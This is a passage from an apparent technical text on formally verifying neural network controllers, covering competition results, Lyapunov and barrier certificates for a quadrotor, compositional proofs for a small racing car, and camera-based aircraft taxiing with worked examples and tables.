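Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and check the output. If the output violates the requirement without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output violates it only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but other tools aren't penalised for reporting a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the software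 that computes the reference output also rounds. Of the competing verifiers, PyRAT accounts for floating-point rounding in its proofs when it runs on an ordinary processor.

The same competition had a new benchmark for cruise control with nonlinear conditions, consisting of one network and 50 instances. Like the two new ACAS Xu benchmarks, it existed only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which allows such conditions, and had no published description, so its connection to the VerSAILLE example is unclear. Five tools solved at least some of the instances:

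| Tool | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 | 1 |
| n2v | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| NNV | 18 | 1 | 31 |

Two years earlier, Teuber and colleagues had to build their own verifier because the existing ones couldn't handle curved conditions. By 2026, three general tools could solve nearly all of these instances, in less than two minutes each on average.

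Some results in the table also conflict. α,β-CROWN solved every instance and found 16 violations, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17. Both must therefore have refuted at least one property that α,β-CROWN had proved, yet none of the three lost any points. Under the rules, this is possible only if the disputed counterexample needed the output tolerance to count, so the network comes within 0.0001 of the limit. An engineer can avoid such borderline cases by using an allowance such as δ to verify a slightly stricter requirement than the car needs.

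## Keeping a quadrotor stable: regions the system must not leave

The safe region for cruise control came from a formula for braking distance. A quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers, has no such simple formula. Its position, tilt and speed all affect one another, which makes it hard to write down the states from which a given neural network can bring it back to a steady hover. Researchers therefore train a second function along with the controller to mark out a region of such states, then run a verifier on the two together.

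### A number that must shrink at every step

The second function is a Lyapunov function, V, which takes the state x and returns one number. For a quadrotor, x is its position, tilt and velocities relative to the target hover. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so it works as a measure of distance from the target. If V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step, the system must approach the target.

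Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares this with how programmers prove that a program finishes, which a Hoare triple alone does not guarantee. They look for a quantity that falls at every step and reaches its minimum only where the program ends.

As a property of a single step, stability looks like this:

P: x lies in a box B, and V(x) ≤ c

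Q: the next state lies in B, and V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

Here κ is a small positive number, such as 0.01. The set of states with V(x) ≤ c is called a sublevel set of V, and c sets its size.

If the property holds, every state in the region leads to another state in the region. The region is therefore an invariant, like the ones in the crosswind and cruise control proofs, and the guarantee has no time limit. With κ = 0.01, V at least halves every 69 steps.

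Q must include the box condition because V is often a neural network too, and it could return small values far from the target. Without that condition, the system could jump to such a place while V kept falling, and nothing would be known about the next step.

### An example with one state variable

Let the state be a single number x with its target at zero. Left alone, x grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step. The controller adds a command u to push it back:

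next state = 1.2x + u, where u is −0.7x clipped to between −1 and 1

The clipping stands for the limited strength of the motors, and two ReLUs are enough to compute it. Take V = x².

When x is between −10/7 and 10/7 (about ±1.43), the command stays within its limits, the next state is 0.5x, and V falls to a quarter of its value. For larger positive x, the command stays at −1 and the next state is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 5. Negative values behave the same way with the signs reversed, so V shrinks for every nonzero x between −5 and 5.

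| x | Next state | V before | V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 16 | 14.44 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 36 | 38.44 |

Let the box run from −10 to 10, with κ = 0.01. A region of size 4 (c = 16) passes, because V falls by almost 10% even at its edge. A region of size 6 (c = 36) fails, and x = 6 is a counterexample.

In this case the controller is at fault, because the state moves from 6 to 6.2 and then 6.44, and never comes back. Although a valid V proves stability, a counterexample doesn't disprove it, because the counterexample can also come from a poor choice of V. A pendulum with friction always comes to rest, yet its angle grows each time it swings up from the bottom. The square of the angle would therefore fail as V, while the pendulum's energy would work.

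### Finding the largest region

A larger c covers more starting states, so engineers look for the largest c that passes. A proof for one value of c also holds for smaller values, and a counterexample also rules out larger ones, so engineers can search by repeatedly halving the gap between a value that passes and one that fails.

In the example, 16 passes and 36 fails. The next four values to try are 26 (fails), 21 (passes), 23.5 (passes) and 24.75 (fails), so the limit lies between 23.5 and 24.75. The limit is about 23.79, which corresponds to x = 4.88. This x is below 5 because V shrinks by less than 1% per step when x is very close to 5.

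A real verifier can return "unknown", which this search must count as a failure. The search may therefore find a region smaller than the largest valid one, and more computing time can enlarge it.

### Joining the controller, the plant and V

The controller returns only a command, but Q is about the next state, so engineers join the controller, the plant model and two copies of V into one network. The controller receives the state x. The plant model receives x and the command, and returns the next state. One copy of V receives the next state and the other receives x. The joined network returns the next state, V(x), and the difference V(next state) − (1 − κ)·V(x), which must not be positive.

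The region still causes a difficulty. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, and a sublevel set usually has a curved edge. Li and colleagues solve this by moving the condition on V(x) from the input to the output. The verifier has to prove that, for every x in the box,

V(x) > c, or the next state is in the box and V shrinks enough.

This is the same property with the "implies" rewritten as an "or". The verifier can drop a piece of the box as soon as it proves either half of the statement there. Li and colleagues warn that a simpler approach, proving that V shrinks throughout the box and then looking for a sublevel set inside it, is likely to fail even when a valid region exists. In the example it would fail because the box contains 6, although the region of size 4 is valid.

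The dependency problem can make even a small joined network hard to verify, since x enters it in several places. In the example, on the piece from x = 3 to x = 4, V after the step lies between 6.76 and 14.44, and 0.99 times V before the step lies between 8.91 and 15.84. Bounding the two separately gives an upper bound of 14.44 − 8.91 = 5.53 on their difference, although the true difference is negative for every x in the piece. On the narrower piece from 3.9 to 4, the two ranges no longer overlap and the proof succeeds. For a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane, which has six state variables, cutting each variable's range into ten parts already gives a million pieces.

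Both quantities are zero at the target, so separate bounds never prove the decrease on a piece that contains it, however small the piece is. One remedy is to allow a tiny tolerance, such as the 0.000001 in an example by Li and colleagues. Another is to leave out a small region around the target. The proof then shows that the system gets close to the target but not that it settles there. It also needs a check that a single step can't take the system from the small region to outside the large one. That check is usually easy, since it doesn't compare two numbers close to zero.

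The proof so far treats time as discrete steps, so it doesn't cover the motion between them. Li and colleagues also give a continuous-time version, in which V must fall at a rate of at least κ·V. To check this, the verifier extends the joined network to compute how V changes with each state variable. Wherever the region touches the edge of the box, the motion must not point outward.

### Staying safe without settling

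Sometimes the system only has to stay out of an unsafe set, such as the states in which a drone touches a wall. Engineers then use a barrier certificate, a function h that is negative at every unsafe state. The one-step property requires that if h(x) ≥ 0 at the current state x, then h(next state) ≥ 0. The system can stay in the region where h ≥ 0 forever without approaching any target.

In the example, suppose states of size above 5 are unsafe, and let h(x) = 25 − x². The region of states up to size 5 meets the barrier condition, because a state of exactly 5 stays at 5 and every smaller state moves inward. The same region fails the Lyapunov condition because V doesn't shrink at 5. The crosswind requirement was also a barrier condition, so it allowed a car to drive one metre to the side of the centre line forever.

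A control barrier function requires only that in every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some permitted command keeps the system safe, whether or not the controller would choose it. This condition combines "for every" with "there is", a combination that Vehicle, for example, can't pass to a verifier. Li and colleagues avoid the problem for systems in which the command has a linear effect on the motion. The best command is then always at a corner of the permitted range, so the verifier only has to take the largest of the values at the corners. A drone with two independent thrusts has four corners. The proof shows only that a safe command exists, so someone still has to make sure that the controller gives one.

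### Two benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2026

The 2026 competition tested both kinds of condition. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, concerns the Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor in a vertical plane. Its single joined network has six inputs and only 275 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. The plant model is a small neural network trained to imitate the quadrotor's equations of motion, so the joined network contains no sines or cosines. Each of the 80 instances covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where V is the Lyapunov function. The time limit averages 27 seconds per instance.

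Cersyve, proposed by Yujie Yang and others, is closer to a barrier certificate. Its networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The region to be checked is the whole bounded state space, whereas the first four ACAS Xu properties cover only parts of theirs. The verifier has to prove that the states the certificate marks as safe satisfy the safety constraint and that the system never leaves this set. Yang and others describe nine control tasks, each with one certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after, but the competition used 12 networks with one instance each.

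| Tool | LSNC-ReLU: proved | LSNC-ReLU: violated | cersyve: proved | cersyve: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | 6 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| CORA | – | – | 5 | 6 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 0 | 6 |

A dash means that the tool solved nothing or didn't take part.

Only two tools proved anything on LSNC-ReLU. The network has about a fiftieth as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, so size can't explain why the other tools failed. More likely, they failed because the joined network uses x repeatedly. The team that created the benchmark also builds one of the two successful tools, and trained the controller with that tool's bounds. But Vibecheck, the other successful tool, got the same results without that advantage.

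The 12 violations limit the value of the 68 proofs. A proof for one ring shows that V shrinks there, but a state that starts in that ring also moves through the rings inside it. If V doesn't shrink enough at even one state in a ring, no sublevel set that includes that state can pass. The benchmark's description doesn't give the rings' boundaries, so the size of the largest valid region is unclear.

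On cersyve, SuperSimple found all six violations but proved nothing. The counterexamples were evidently easy to find, while the proofs required splitting the input region or the ReLUs. α,β-CROWN took between one and three seconds for each proof. The results split evenly between violations and proofs, which would be consistent with certificates that failed before fine-tuning and passed afterwards.

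### Training a controller that a verifier can handle

A network trained only to fly well may have no V that a verifier can confirm. Most recent methods therefore train the controller and V together and include the property in the training goal.

In the basic method, the training software searches for counterexamples, which are states that violate the property, adds them to the training data and adjusts both functions. It repeats this until the search finds no more violations, and then the verifier checks the finished networks. Li and colleagues note that the method usually needs a carefully designed starting point, and that the networks can still be hard to verify because a property can hold by a margin too small for the verifier's bounds to confirm.

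Certified training, the approach behind the LSNC-ReLU controller, addresses the second weakness by using the verifier's bounds during training. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) describes the method. The software divides the box into pieces and computes a bound on the worst violation in each. The bound comes from sums and products of the network's weights, so the software can work out how to change the weights to lower it. Each bound should be zero or less, but in the one-dimensional example the piece from 3 to 4 had a bound of 5.53. Training would adjust the weights to lower that bound and, if that didn't work, split the piece in two.

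Li and colleagues report that verification took a fifth as long for a planar quadrotor controller trained this way as for one trained on counterexamples. The verifier can also start from the final list of pieces, which saves time. The method still has limits, and according to the 2024 paper, difficulty with large numbers of state variables may be a fundamental one.

Choosing where to train is also difficult. The region can't grow beyond the training box, but if the box is large, most of its states may be beyond recovery. A ball that just fits inside a box takes up 79% of it in two dimensions but only 8% in six. If the ball is half as wide, its share in six dimensions drops to about 0.1%, so random sampling would almost always miss it. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) uses a theorem by Zubov, under which a suitable V reaches 1 exactly at the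 border of the states that return to the target. The current estimate of V can then guide the choice of training states, and the box grows during training. This first stage produces a roughly working controller and V, which further training refines.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, also let the box grow. Their V has the form

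V(x) = (quadratic function of x) × (1 + α·tanh(n(x) − n(0))),

where n is a neural network, α is between 0 and 1, and tanh always lies between −1 and 1. The second factor is therefore always positive, and V is zero only at the target, whatever the network n computes. Nobody has to verify this part. The training starts from a controller and a quadratic V that an older method provides, and then proceeds as follows:

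1. Pick random states in the box, search from them for the worst violations, and adjust the controller and V.
2. After enough rounds without a violation among the random states, simulate the system from a larger box and keep the runs that return to the target.
3. Enlarge the box to contain those runs, and stop when it no longer grows.
4. Use α,β-CROWN to find the largest c that passes, by the halving search described above.

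In two numerical examples, the resulting regions had up to 78 times the volume of those the older method could certify. That method loses information by replacing every nonlinear part of the system with a simple quadratic bound. When there are many state variables, a large difference in volume can reflect a much smaller difference in width. With six variables, doubling a region's width in every direction makes its volume 64 times larger.

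These methods let training choose the region as well as the controller, so training partly determines what is verified. An unsuitable V does no harm because it fails to verify. However, the choice of region matters, because even a controller that can recover only from tiny disturbances has a valid region, though a very small one.

### A proof about a model of the quadrotor

The most obvious objection to these proofs is that they apply to the plant model rather than the plant. Suppose the real system in the one-dimensional example grows by a factor of 1.3 per step, not 1.2. From x = 4 it moves to 4.2, then to 4.46, and never returns to the region of size 4, even though the proof that the model stays in that region is still correct.

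The usual fix is to include the error in the model. Let the next state be 1.2x + u + e, where the size of e is at most a tenth of the size of x. The verifier treats e as another input, like the rounding error in the cruise control proof. The region of size 4 now correctly fails. A region of size 3 passes, because the worst possible next state from its edge is 2.9.

Wind needs a slightly different condition, because a gust can push a drone away from its target even when it is exactly there, so V can't shrink in every state. Li and colleagues allow V to rise by an amount that depends on the disturbance and is never more than some limit ν:

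V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ν.

The system still can't leave the region if ν is at most κ·c, because even from the edge, where V = c, the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)·c + κ·c = c. Junnarkar and colleagues cover outside disturbances and model errors together, and their guarantee holds for every error within the stated bounds.

This has a price. Larger error bounds leave a smaller region, and every error variable gives the verifier another input range to cut up.

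For LSNC-ReLU, an engineer would need two error bounds, and the benchmark's description mentions neither. The first bounds the difference between the learned plant model and the equations it imitates. A verifier could help here, since α,β-CROWN can also handle the sines, cosines and products in such equations. The second bounds the difference between the equations and an actual quadrotor, with its worn propellers, changing battery voltage and turbulence near the ground. It has to come from flight measurements, and the error in a later flight can always exceed it.

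## A small racing car: chaining guarantees from turn to turn

A Lyapunov function describes a system returning to one target, but a racing car has to keep moving between walls, possibly on a track its designers have never seen. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore divided the track into segments, proved a guarantee for each type and joined the guarantees together.

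They used a simulation of the F1/10, a small car from an autonomous racing competition. The track is 1.5 metres wide and can contain five types of segment: straights, and left or right turns of 90 or 120 degrees.

### The rule of sequence

Each type of segment has its own triple:

P: at the start of the segment, the car's position, heading and speed lie in the entry set

Q: the car reaches the end of the segment with its position, heading and speed in the exit set, and hits no wall on the way

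This is a closed-loop property. The controller steers ten times a second, so a single turn takes around 50 runs of the network. The triple is also stronger than Hoare's, because it guarantees that the car gets to the end.

Hoare's rule of sequence joins two triples. If {P} A {R} and {R} B {Q} hold, so does {P} A then B {Q}. The two middle conditions can differ, by the rule about weaker requirements, as long as the exit set of the first turn lies inside the entry set of the second.

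Suppose a car always leaves a right turn within 0.3 metres of the centre line, and the guarantee for a left turn covers any car that enters within 0.5 metres of it. Every car that leaves the right turn is then covered for the left turn. If cars also leave the left turn within 0.3 metres and the right turn's guarantee also covers entry within 0.5, the guarantees hold for any number of alternating turns. But if the left turn's guarantee covered only 0.2 metres, a car arriving 0.25 metres off centre would have no guarantee, although it might still get round. The car's heading and speed as it leaves one turn must also be within the range covered by the guarantee for the next.

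Five types of segment make 25 possible pairs. Once all 25 fit, the guarantee covers every track built from these segments, and ten segments can be arranged in nearly ten million ways.

### Where the entry and exit sets came from

A program chooses the sets by simulation. It starts with small boxes and drives the simulated car from random states in them. If a run ends outside the exit box, the program enlarges that box to include the end point. If the end point is then outside the entry box of a possible next segment, the program enlarges the entry box too. It stops when the boxes no longer need to grow, and fails if a box would have to include a state that leads to a crash. Simulation only tests the boxes, so a verifier still has to prove the triples. Ivanov and colleagues needed three or four attempts, with different training rewards, to get a controller that passed.

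All five segments ended up with the same very small entry set. The car must be between 0 and 8 centimetres to the right of the centre line, point within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead and travel at exactly 2.4 m/s. The set is 24 centimetres long, the distance the car covers between two steering commands. It contains only one speed because the throttle is constant. In the model, a car starting from rest approaches 2.4 m/s but never reaches it, so the set excludes cars that started from rest.

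### Following every path through a turn

To prove a triple, a tool has to follow every path from the entry set at once, which is called reachability analysis. The tool starts with the whole entry set and computes an enclosure, a set certain to contain every state the car could be in one step later. It then repeats this from each new enclosure. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, describe each step as two computations, which enclose first the commands the network could give and then the states those commands could lead to. If no enclosure touches a wall, the car is safe. If one does, the car may crash there, or the enclosure may be too large.

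The racing car adds a third computation because its network receives LiDAR readings instead of the car's position. A LiDAR is a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, and the simulated one has 21 beams with a range of 5 metres. If a beam points straight at a wall 0.75 metres away, its reading hardly changes when the car's heading is off by a degree. A beam 80 degrees from that direction reads 4.32 metres, and one more degree makes it 4.79. A small uncertainty about the heading therefore becomes a large uncertainty about the network's input. Near a corner, a beam may also hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow each case as a separate branch.

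The car also has to recognise which segment it is in. One network predicts the type of segment ahead, and five others, one per type, detect when the car has left the segment. The prediction can be wrong because, for example, a sharp turn looks exactly like a straight when the corner is more than 5 metres away. Ivanov and colleagues therefore verified the complete controller without assuming correct predictions. They proved that the car still reaches the exit set safely when the controller uses the wrong steering network.

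### Why enclosures grow

Suppose the car starts at most 0.1 metres from the centre line, and at each step the controller moves it halfway back. If p is the current offset and u = −0.5p is the controller's correction, the new offset is p + u. After five steps the car is at most 3.125 millimetres off centre.

A tool that bounds p and u separately adds a range of ±0.1 to a range of ±0.05 and gets ±0.15. This is the dependency problem again, and here it compounds because each step multiplies the range by 1.5. After five steps the enclosure reaches 0.76 metres and includes the wall, 0.75 metres from the centre line.

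Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, which loses less information. It rewrites the network in the same mathematical form as the car's motion, so that another tool, Flow*, can track both together with polynomials. The polynomials preserve much of the connection between p and u, but each step still adds some error. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, lists Verisig among the early methods that often had large errors of this kind.

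Chaining stops the growth at the end of each segment. If the car leaves a turn within 0.1 metres of the centre line and the computation overstates this by 0.2 metres, the enclosure reaches 0.3 metres, which still fits inside an entry set of 0.5 metres. The tool can then discard the enclosure, because the proof for the next segment starts from the entry set, which is the same size at every turn. The tradeoff is that every controller must be able to bring the car back from anywhere in the entry set, including places the car may never reach.

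### What the proof took

To keep the enclosures small, Ivanov and colleagues cut the entry set into squares of 5 millimetres and verified each one separately:

| Segment | Pieces | Average hours per piece |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees right | 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 90 degrees left | 1,000 | 7.1 |
| 120 degrees right | 1,000 | 12.2 |
| 120 degrees left | 1,000 | 11.4 |
| straight, first part | 20 | 0.9 |
| straight, repeating part | 1 | 0.04 |

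The total is about 36,500 hours, or 19 days with all 80 cores of the machine busy. Some pieces split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. The networks, which have two hidden layers of at most 64 units, accounted for only about 5% of the time. The sensor accounted for most of the rest. When the controller received the exact position and heading instead, each turn needed only 24 pieces, and each piece took less than five minutes, even though the entry set was 30 centimetres wide.

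Straights can have any length above a minimum, so the proof for them had to use induction. Ivanov and colleagues proved that the car keeps returning to a small set of states after a fixed number of steps and stays inside a larger set in between. Trying to prove that the car never leaves a single set would fail, because a car at the edge of the set and pointing slightly outwards will leave it before the controller can correct the heading.

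They also tried to train a single network for a whole example track. Even with 256 units per layer, none completed a lap.

The proof concerns a simulated car with an ideal sensor. An earlier paper, *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), tested verified controllers on the real car in a single turn. About 90% of the runs were safe when all reflective surfaces were covered, but the car crashed more often when they were uncovered, because reflected beams gave wrong distances. A real scan also has 1,081 beams, while Verisig could handle about 40.

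One response is to give each triple a probability of failure. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) use recorded sensor readings to estimate how often the network misjudges each state, then compute the chance that a segment ends in a crash or takes too long. In the simplest case these chances add up, so if every segment fails at most once in 1,000 runs from any permitted start, a track of 20 segments fails at most once in 50 runs. This method replaces the assumption of an ideal sensor with the assumption that the recordings are typical of later use.

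### A condition for every step instead

The crosswind proof used an invariant that holds after every step, so it needed no chain of enclosures. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, measure how long a program takes to check such an invariant. Their networks steer an object through a two-dimensional maze, and the invariant is that the object stays inside a given rectangle. When they gave the network and the object's motion to the solver Z3 as one problem, Z3 timed out after an hour for every network with more than 56 units in each of its two layers.

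They then applied the rule of sequence within a single step:

{invariant} network {bridge} and {bridge} motion {invariant}

The condition linking the network to the car's motion must cover position and command together, because moving right is safe in some places and not in others. The program divides the rectangle into pieces, bounds the network's commands on each piece, and uses Z3 only to check the motion. This took at most about five seconds, even with 1,024 units per layer, and the resulting guarantee holds for unlimited time.

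But someone has to supply the invariant, and an object that never moved would satisfy this one. For a car in a bend, an invariant would have to describe which headings are safe at each position. The racing car's triples only need simple boxes at the ends of each segment, and they also prove that the car gets round.

### Closed-loop tools in 2026

Reachability tools have become much faster since Verisig, at least on small problems. They meet every year in the neural network category of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for closed-loop verification. In 2026, according to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so the table leaves it out:

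| Benchmark | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cruise control | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| quadrotor, 12 state variables | 50 | 33 s | 58 min | not proved |
| robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 30 | 7 min | 2 min | not proved |
| same robot, trained on sets of states | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| spacecraft docking | 40 | not proved | – | not proved |
| balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | smaller start set only | not proved | – |

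A dash means that the tool reported no result.

The two rows for the robot show how much training matters. CORA needed about 180 times as long for the ordinary controller as for the other one. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to cut the start set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only when each starting range was a hundredth as wide.

Nobody has yet solved the docking benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues blame its curved speed limit, which rises with the distance to the target. But growing enclosures seem to be at least part of the problem, since CORA's enclosure explodes while the simulated paths stay well behaved, and JuliaReach found a proof with half the range of starting speeds.

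The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. None of the competition's networks has more than 1,000 units or 12 inputs, so even the racing car's 21 beams would be more inputs than any of them takes.

### Repairing a broken link

Suppose the enclosure at the end of a right turn reaches 0.55 metres, but the next segment's precondition allows only 0.5. The easiest remedy is to split the entry set into smaller pieces, which may remove the excess if it is only computational error. If the car really drifts that far, someone has to change the controller.

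Retraining is risky because it can change the network's response to any input. Each of the racing car's proofs covers the whole controller, so retraining one steering network could invalidate the proofs for all five segments. Changing only the last command before the failure often doesn't prevent it. In the cruise control example, a car 9 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s can't stop in time, so the controller has to brake earlier.

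Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the failed proof to find where to intervene. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the states into cells and give one fixed command in each:

1. Compute enclosures forwards until one could reach an unsafe state.
2. Look for a different command at that point that avoids it.
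3. If there is none, go back one step and look for a command that can be followed safely for two steps, then go back another step and require three, and so on.
4. Combine the changes. Two repairs may need different commands in the same cell, so a solver looks for a choice that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original controller.
5. Change only those cells and resume the proof from the earliest step affected.

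Kresse and colleagues proved that ReachECO always stops and that any controller it returns as safe is safe in the model. It returns "unknown" if it finds no repair even at the first step.

It repaired all five of their cruise control networks, with a guarantee that holds for unlimited time. Repairs took an average of 19 seconds when the specification listed only collisions as unsafe, and 2 seconds when it also included the braking curve. The faster repairs changed about 8% of the cells, whereas retraining on the counterexamples changed 97%.

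Another controller, for a simulated car, had completed 1,000 test runs without failing, but the verifier could not prove it safe. After ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, the proof succeeded. The test runs almost never visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original commands there were dangerous or the enclosures were too large, so some of the changes may have been unnecessary.

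ReachECO can't repair the racing car's networks as they are, because their commands vary continuously with the sensor readings. It has also handled only systems with few state variables, and its search takes a lot of computation when it has to go back many steps. But small repairs would suit a chain of turns, because the proof for a segment still holds if the segment's enclosures never touch a changed cell. That segment wouldn't need another 10,000 hours of verification.

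## Taxiing by camera: regions that cannot be written in pixels

The racing car's 21 distances follow from its position by geometry, so a tool can compute them. A camera image depends on much more than position. Suppose an aircraft steers itself along a runway using a camera on its right wing. An engineer can write the region "within 5 metres of the centre line" as −5 ≤ p ≤ 5, where p is the aircraft's position in metres to the left or right of the line. But the network receives an image instead of p. Light, weather, shadows and tyre marks all change the pixels while p stays the same, and nobody has a formula for converting metres into pixels, so the engineer cannot write the same region as a set of images. The embedding gap is therefore widest in this case.

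Two simple substitutes don't work. The first is a precondition that allows every possible image, with each pixel anywhere between black and white. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a verifier then always finds counterexamples, and that experts reject them because they look nothing like what a camera would record. The second is a robustness region around one photograph. Its images are realistic, but they show nearly the same scene, and moving the aircraft half a metre to the left can change many pixels by more than the region allows.

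### A network that draws the runway

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues solved this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) by adding a generator, a second network that turns a state into an image. (Guy Katz, the first author of *Reluplex*, is a different person.) They trained it as a conditional generative adversarial network, in which the generator produces an image for a given state, another network tries to tell generated images from real ones, and each improves by training against the other.

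The generator has four inputs:

- p, the distance from the centre line in metres
- θ, the heading error in degrees
- z₁ and z₂, two latent variables, which have no fixed meaning but let the generator draw different images of the same state

Its image goes straight into the controller. Together they form one network with four inputs, in which the image is only an intermediate result. The precondition can now be an ordinary box:

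for every p, θ, z₁, z₂:
(4.9 ≤ p ≤ 5.1 and −0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.2 and −0.8 ≤ z₁ ≤ 0.8 and −0.8 ≤ z₂ ≤ 0.8)
implies lowest ≤ controller(generator(p, θ, z₁, z₂)) ≤ highest.

Both networks are small. The original colour images have 200 by 360 pixels, but the controller reads a grey version of only 8 by 16. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the reduction: a program divides the picture into 128 squares and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each. Their controller has 32 ReLUs in three hidden layers. It estimates p and θ, and a fixed rule then sets the steering angle in degrees:

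steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The first generator was too complicated to verify, so Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a simpler one, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each, to imitate it. About 97% of the ReLUs in the combined generator and controller network are used to generate the image.

### From steering ranges to a guarantee

The states run from −11 to 11 metres and from −30 to 30 degrees. Sydney Katz and colleagues divided each range into 128 parts, giving 16,384 cells of about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier computed the lowest and highest steering angles that the joined network could return. The verifier finds the tightest postcondition it can prove for each cell, so nobody had to choose these limits in advance. The next stage of the analysis uses these postconditions.

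The steering rule sets a minimum width for these ranges. At p = 5 and θ = 0, perfect estimates would give a steering angle of −3.7 degrees, and the angle would vary by about a third of a degree across one cell. The verifier's range must also cover the network's errors in estimating p and θ for every setting of the latent variables.

The aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and gets a new command once per second. From p = 5 and θ = 0, a command of −3.7 degrees turns it by about 3.7 degrees over the next second and moves it 16 centimetres towards the centre line. If the verifier could only bound the command between −4.7 and −2.7 degrees, the new heading could lie anywhere in a 2-degree range, which spans about four cells. A program marks every cell the aircraft could reach, then repeats the calculation from each marked cell.

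This led to two closed-loop guarantees. The first is that the aircraft stays on the runway, within 10 metres of the centre line. The analysis finds the states for which this holds by working backwards from the cells off the runway, much as Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. The second is that the controller guides the aircraft towards the centre. From every state within 10 metres and 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrinks for about 20 seconds and then stops changing. This final set is invariant, so the guarantee has no time limit.

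Staying on the runway is a much weaker requirement than the one Boeing set for TaxiNet, the system behind this example. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), TaxiNet should always stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Proving that would require a smaller starting region and a final set that lies within those limits.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) showed that much of the computed set came from the method, not the controller. The original analysis bounds the state and the command separately, which brings back the dependency problem, and rounds the result outwards to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues analysed the network and the aircraft's motion together, two seconds at a time so that they rounded less often. Starting from a single cell,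 the aircraft could reach 25 cells after two seconds by their analysis, compared with 55 by the original. The final set shrank from 661 cells to 240. This took 3,955 machine-hours, while the same joint analysis one second at a time took 51 hours and ended with 383 cells.

Rounding to cells also has an odd consequence. More frequent commands normally improve steering, but they make the proof harder. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured how much of the state space they could prove safe from leaving the runway:

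| Commands per second | States proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

At 100 commands per second, the aircraft moves sideways by at most 2.5 centimetres between commands, but a cell is 17 centimetres wide. If the aircraft might have crossed into the next cell, the program adds that whole cell to the computed set of possible positions. The set can therefore spread by one cell per step, much faster than the aircraft can move sideways.

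### LinearizeNN and requirements that refer to the input

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoided these steps by treating the steering as continuous. Tools that follow continuous motion need a simple formula for the command, so around each cell they replaced the network with a linear function of its input plus a band of uncertainty. They fitted the function to sampled outputs of the network and set the band from the largest differences between the function and those outputs. With this replacement, they proved 84% of the state space safe.

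Samples can miss the largest difference, so a verifier has to confirm each band:

for every x in the region: a·x + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ a·x + b + U.

The linear function is a·x + b, and L and U are the lower and upper edges of the band. The output limits depend on the input, so the postcondition must include x. The crosswind requirement also included the input, and Marabou accepted it. But ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues wanted to use α,β-CROWN and nnenum, which accepted conditions on the inputs and conditions on the outputs, but not conditions that combined them.

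They got around this by adding a skip connection to the network, which carries a copy of the input past all the layers and places it next to the output. One more linear layer then computes f(x) − a·x − b. The requirement becomes an ordinary one, that this new output lies between L and U.

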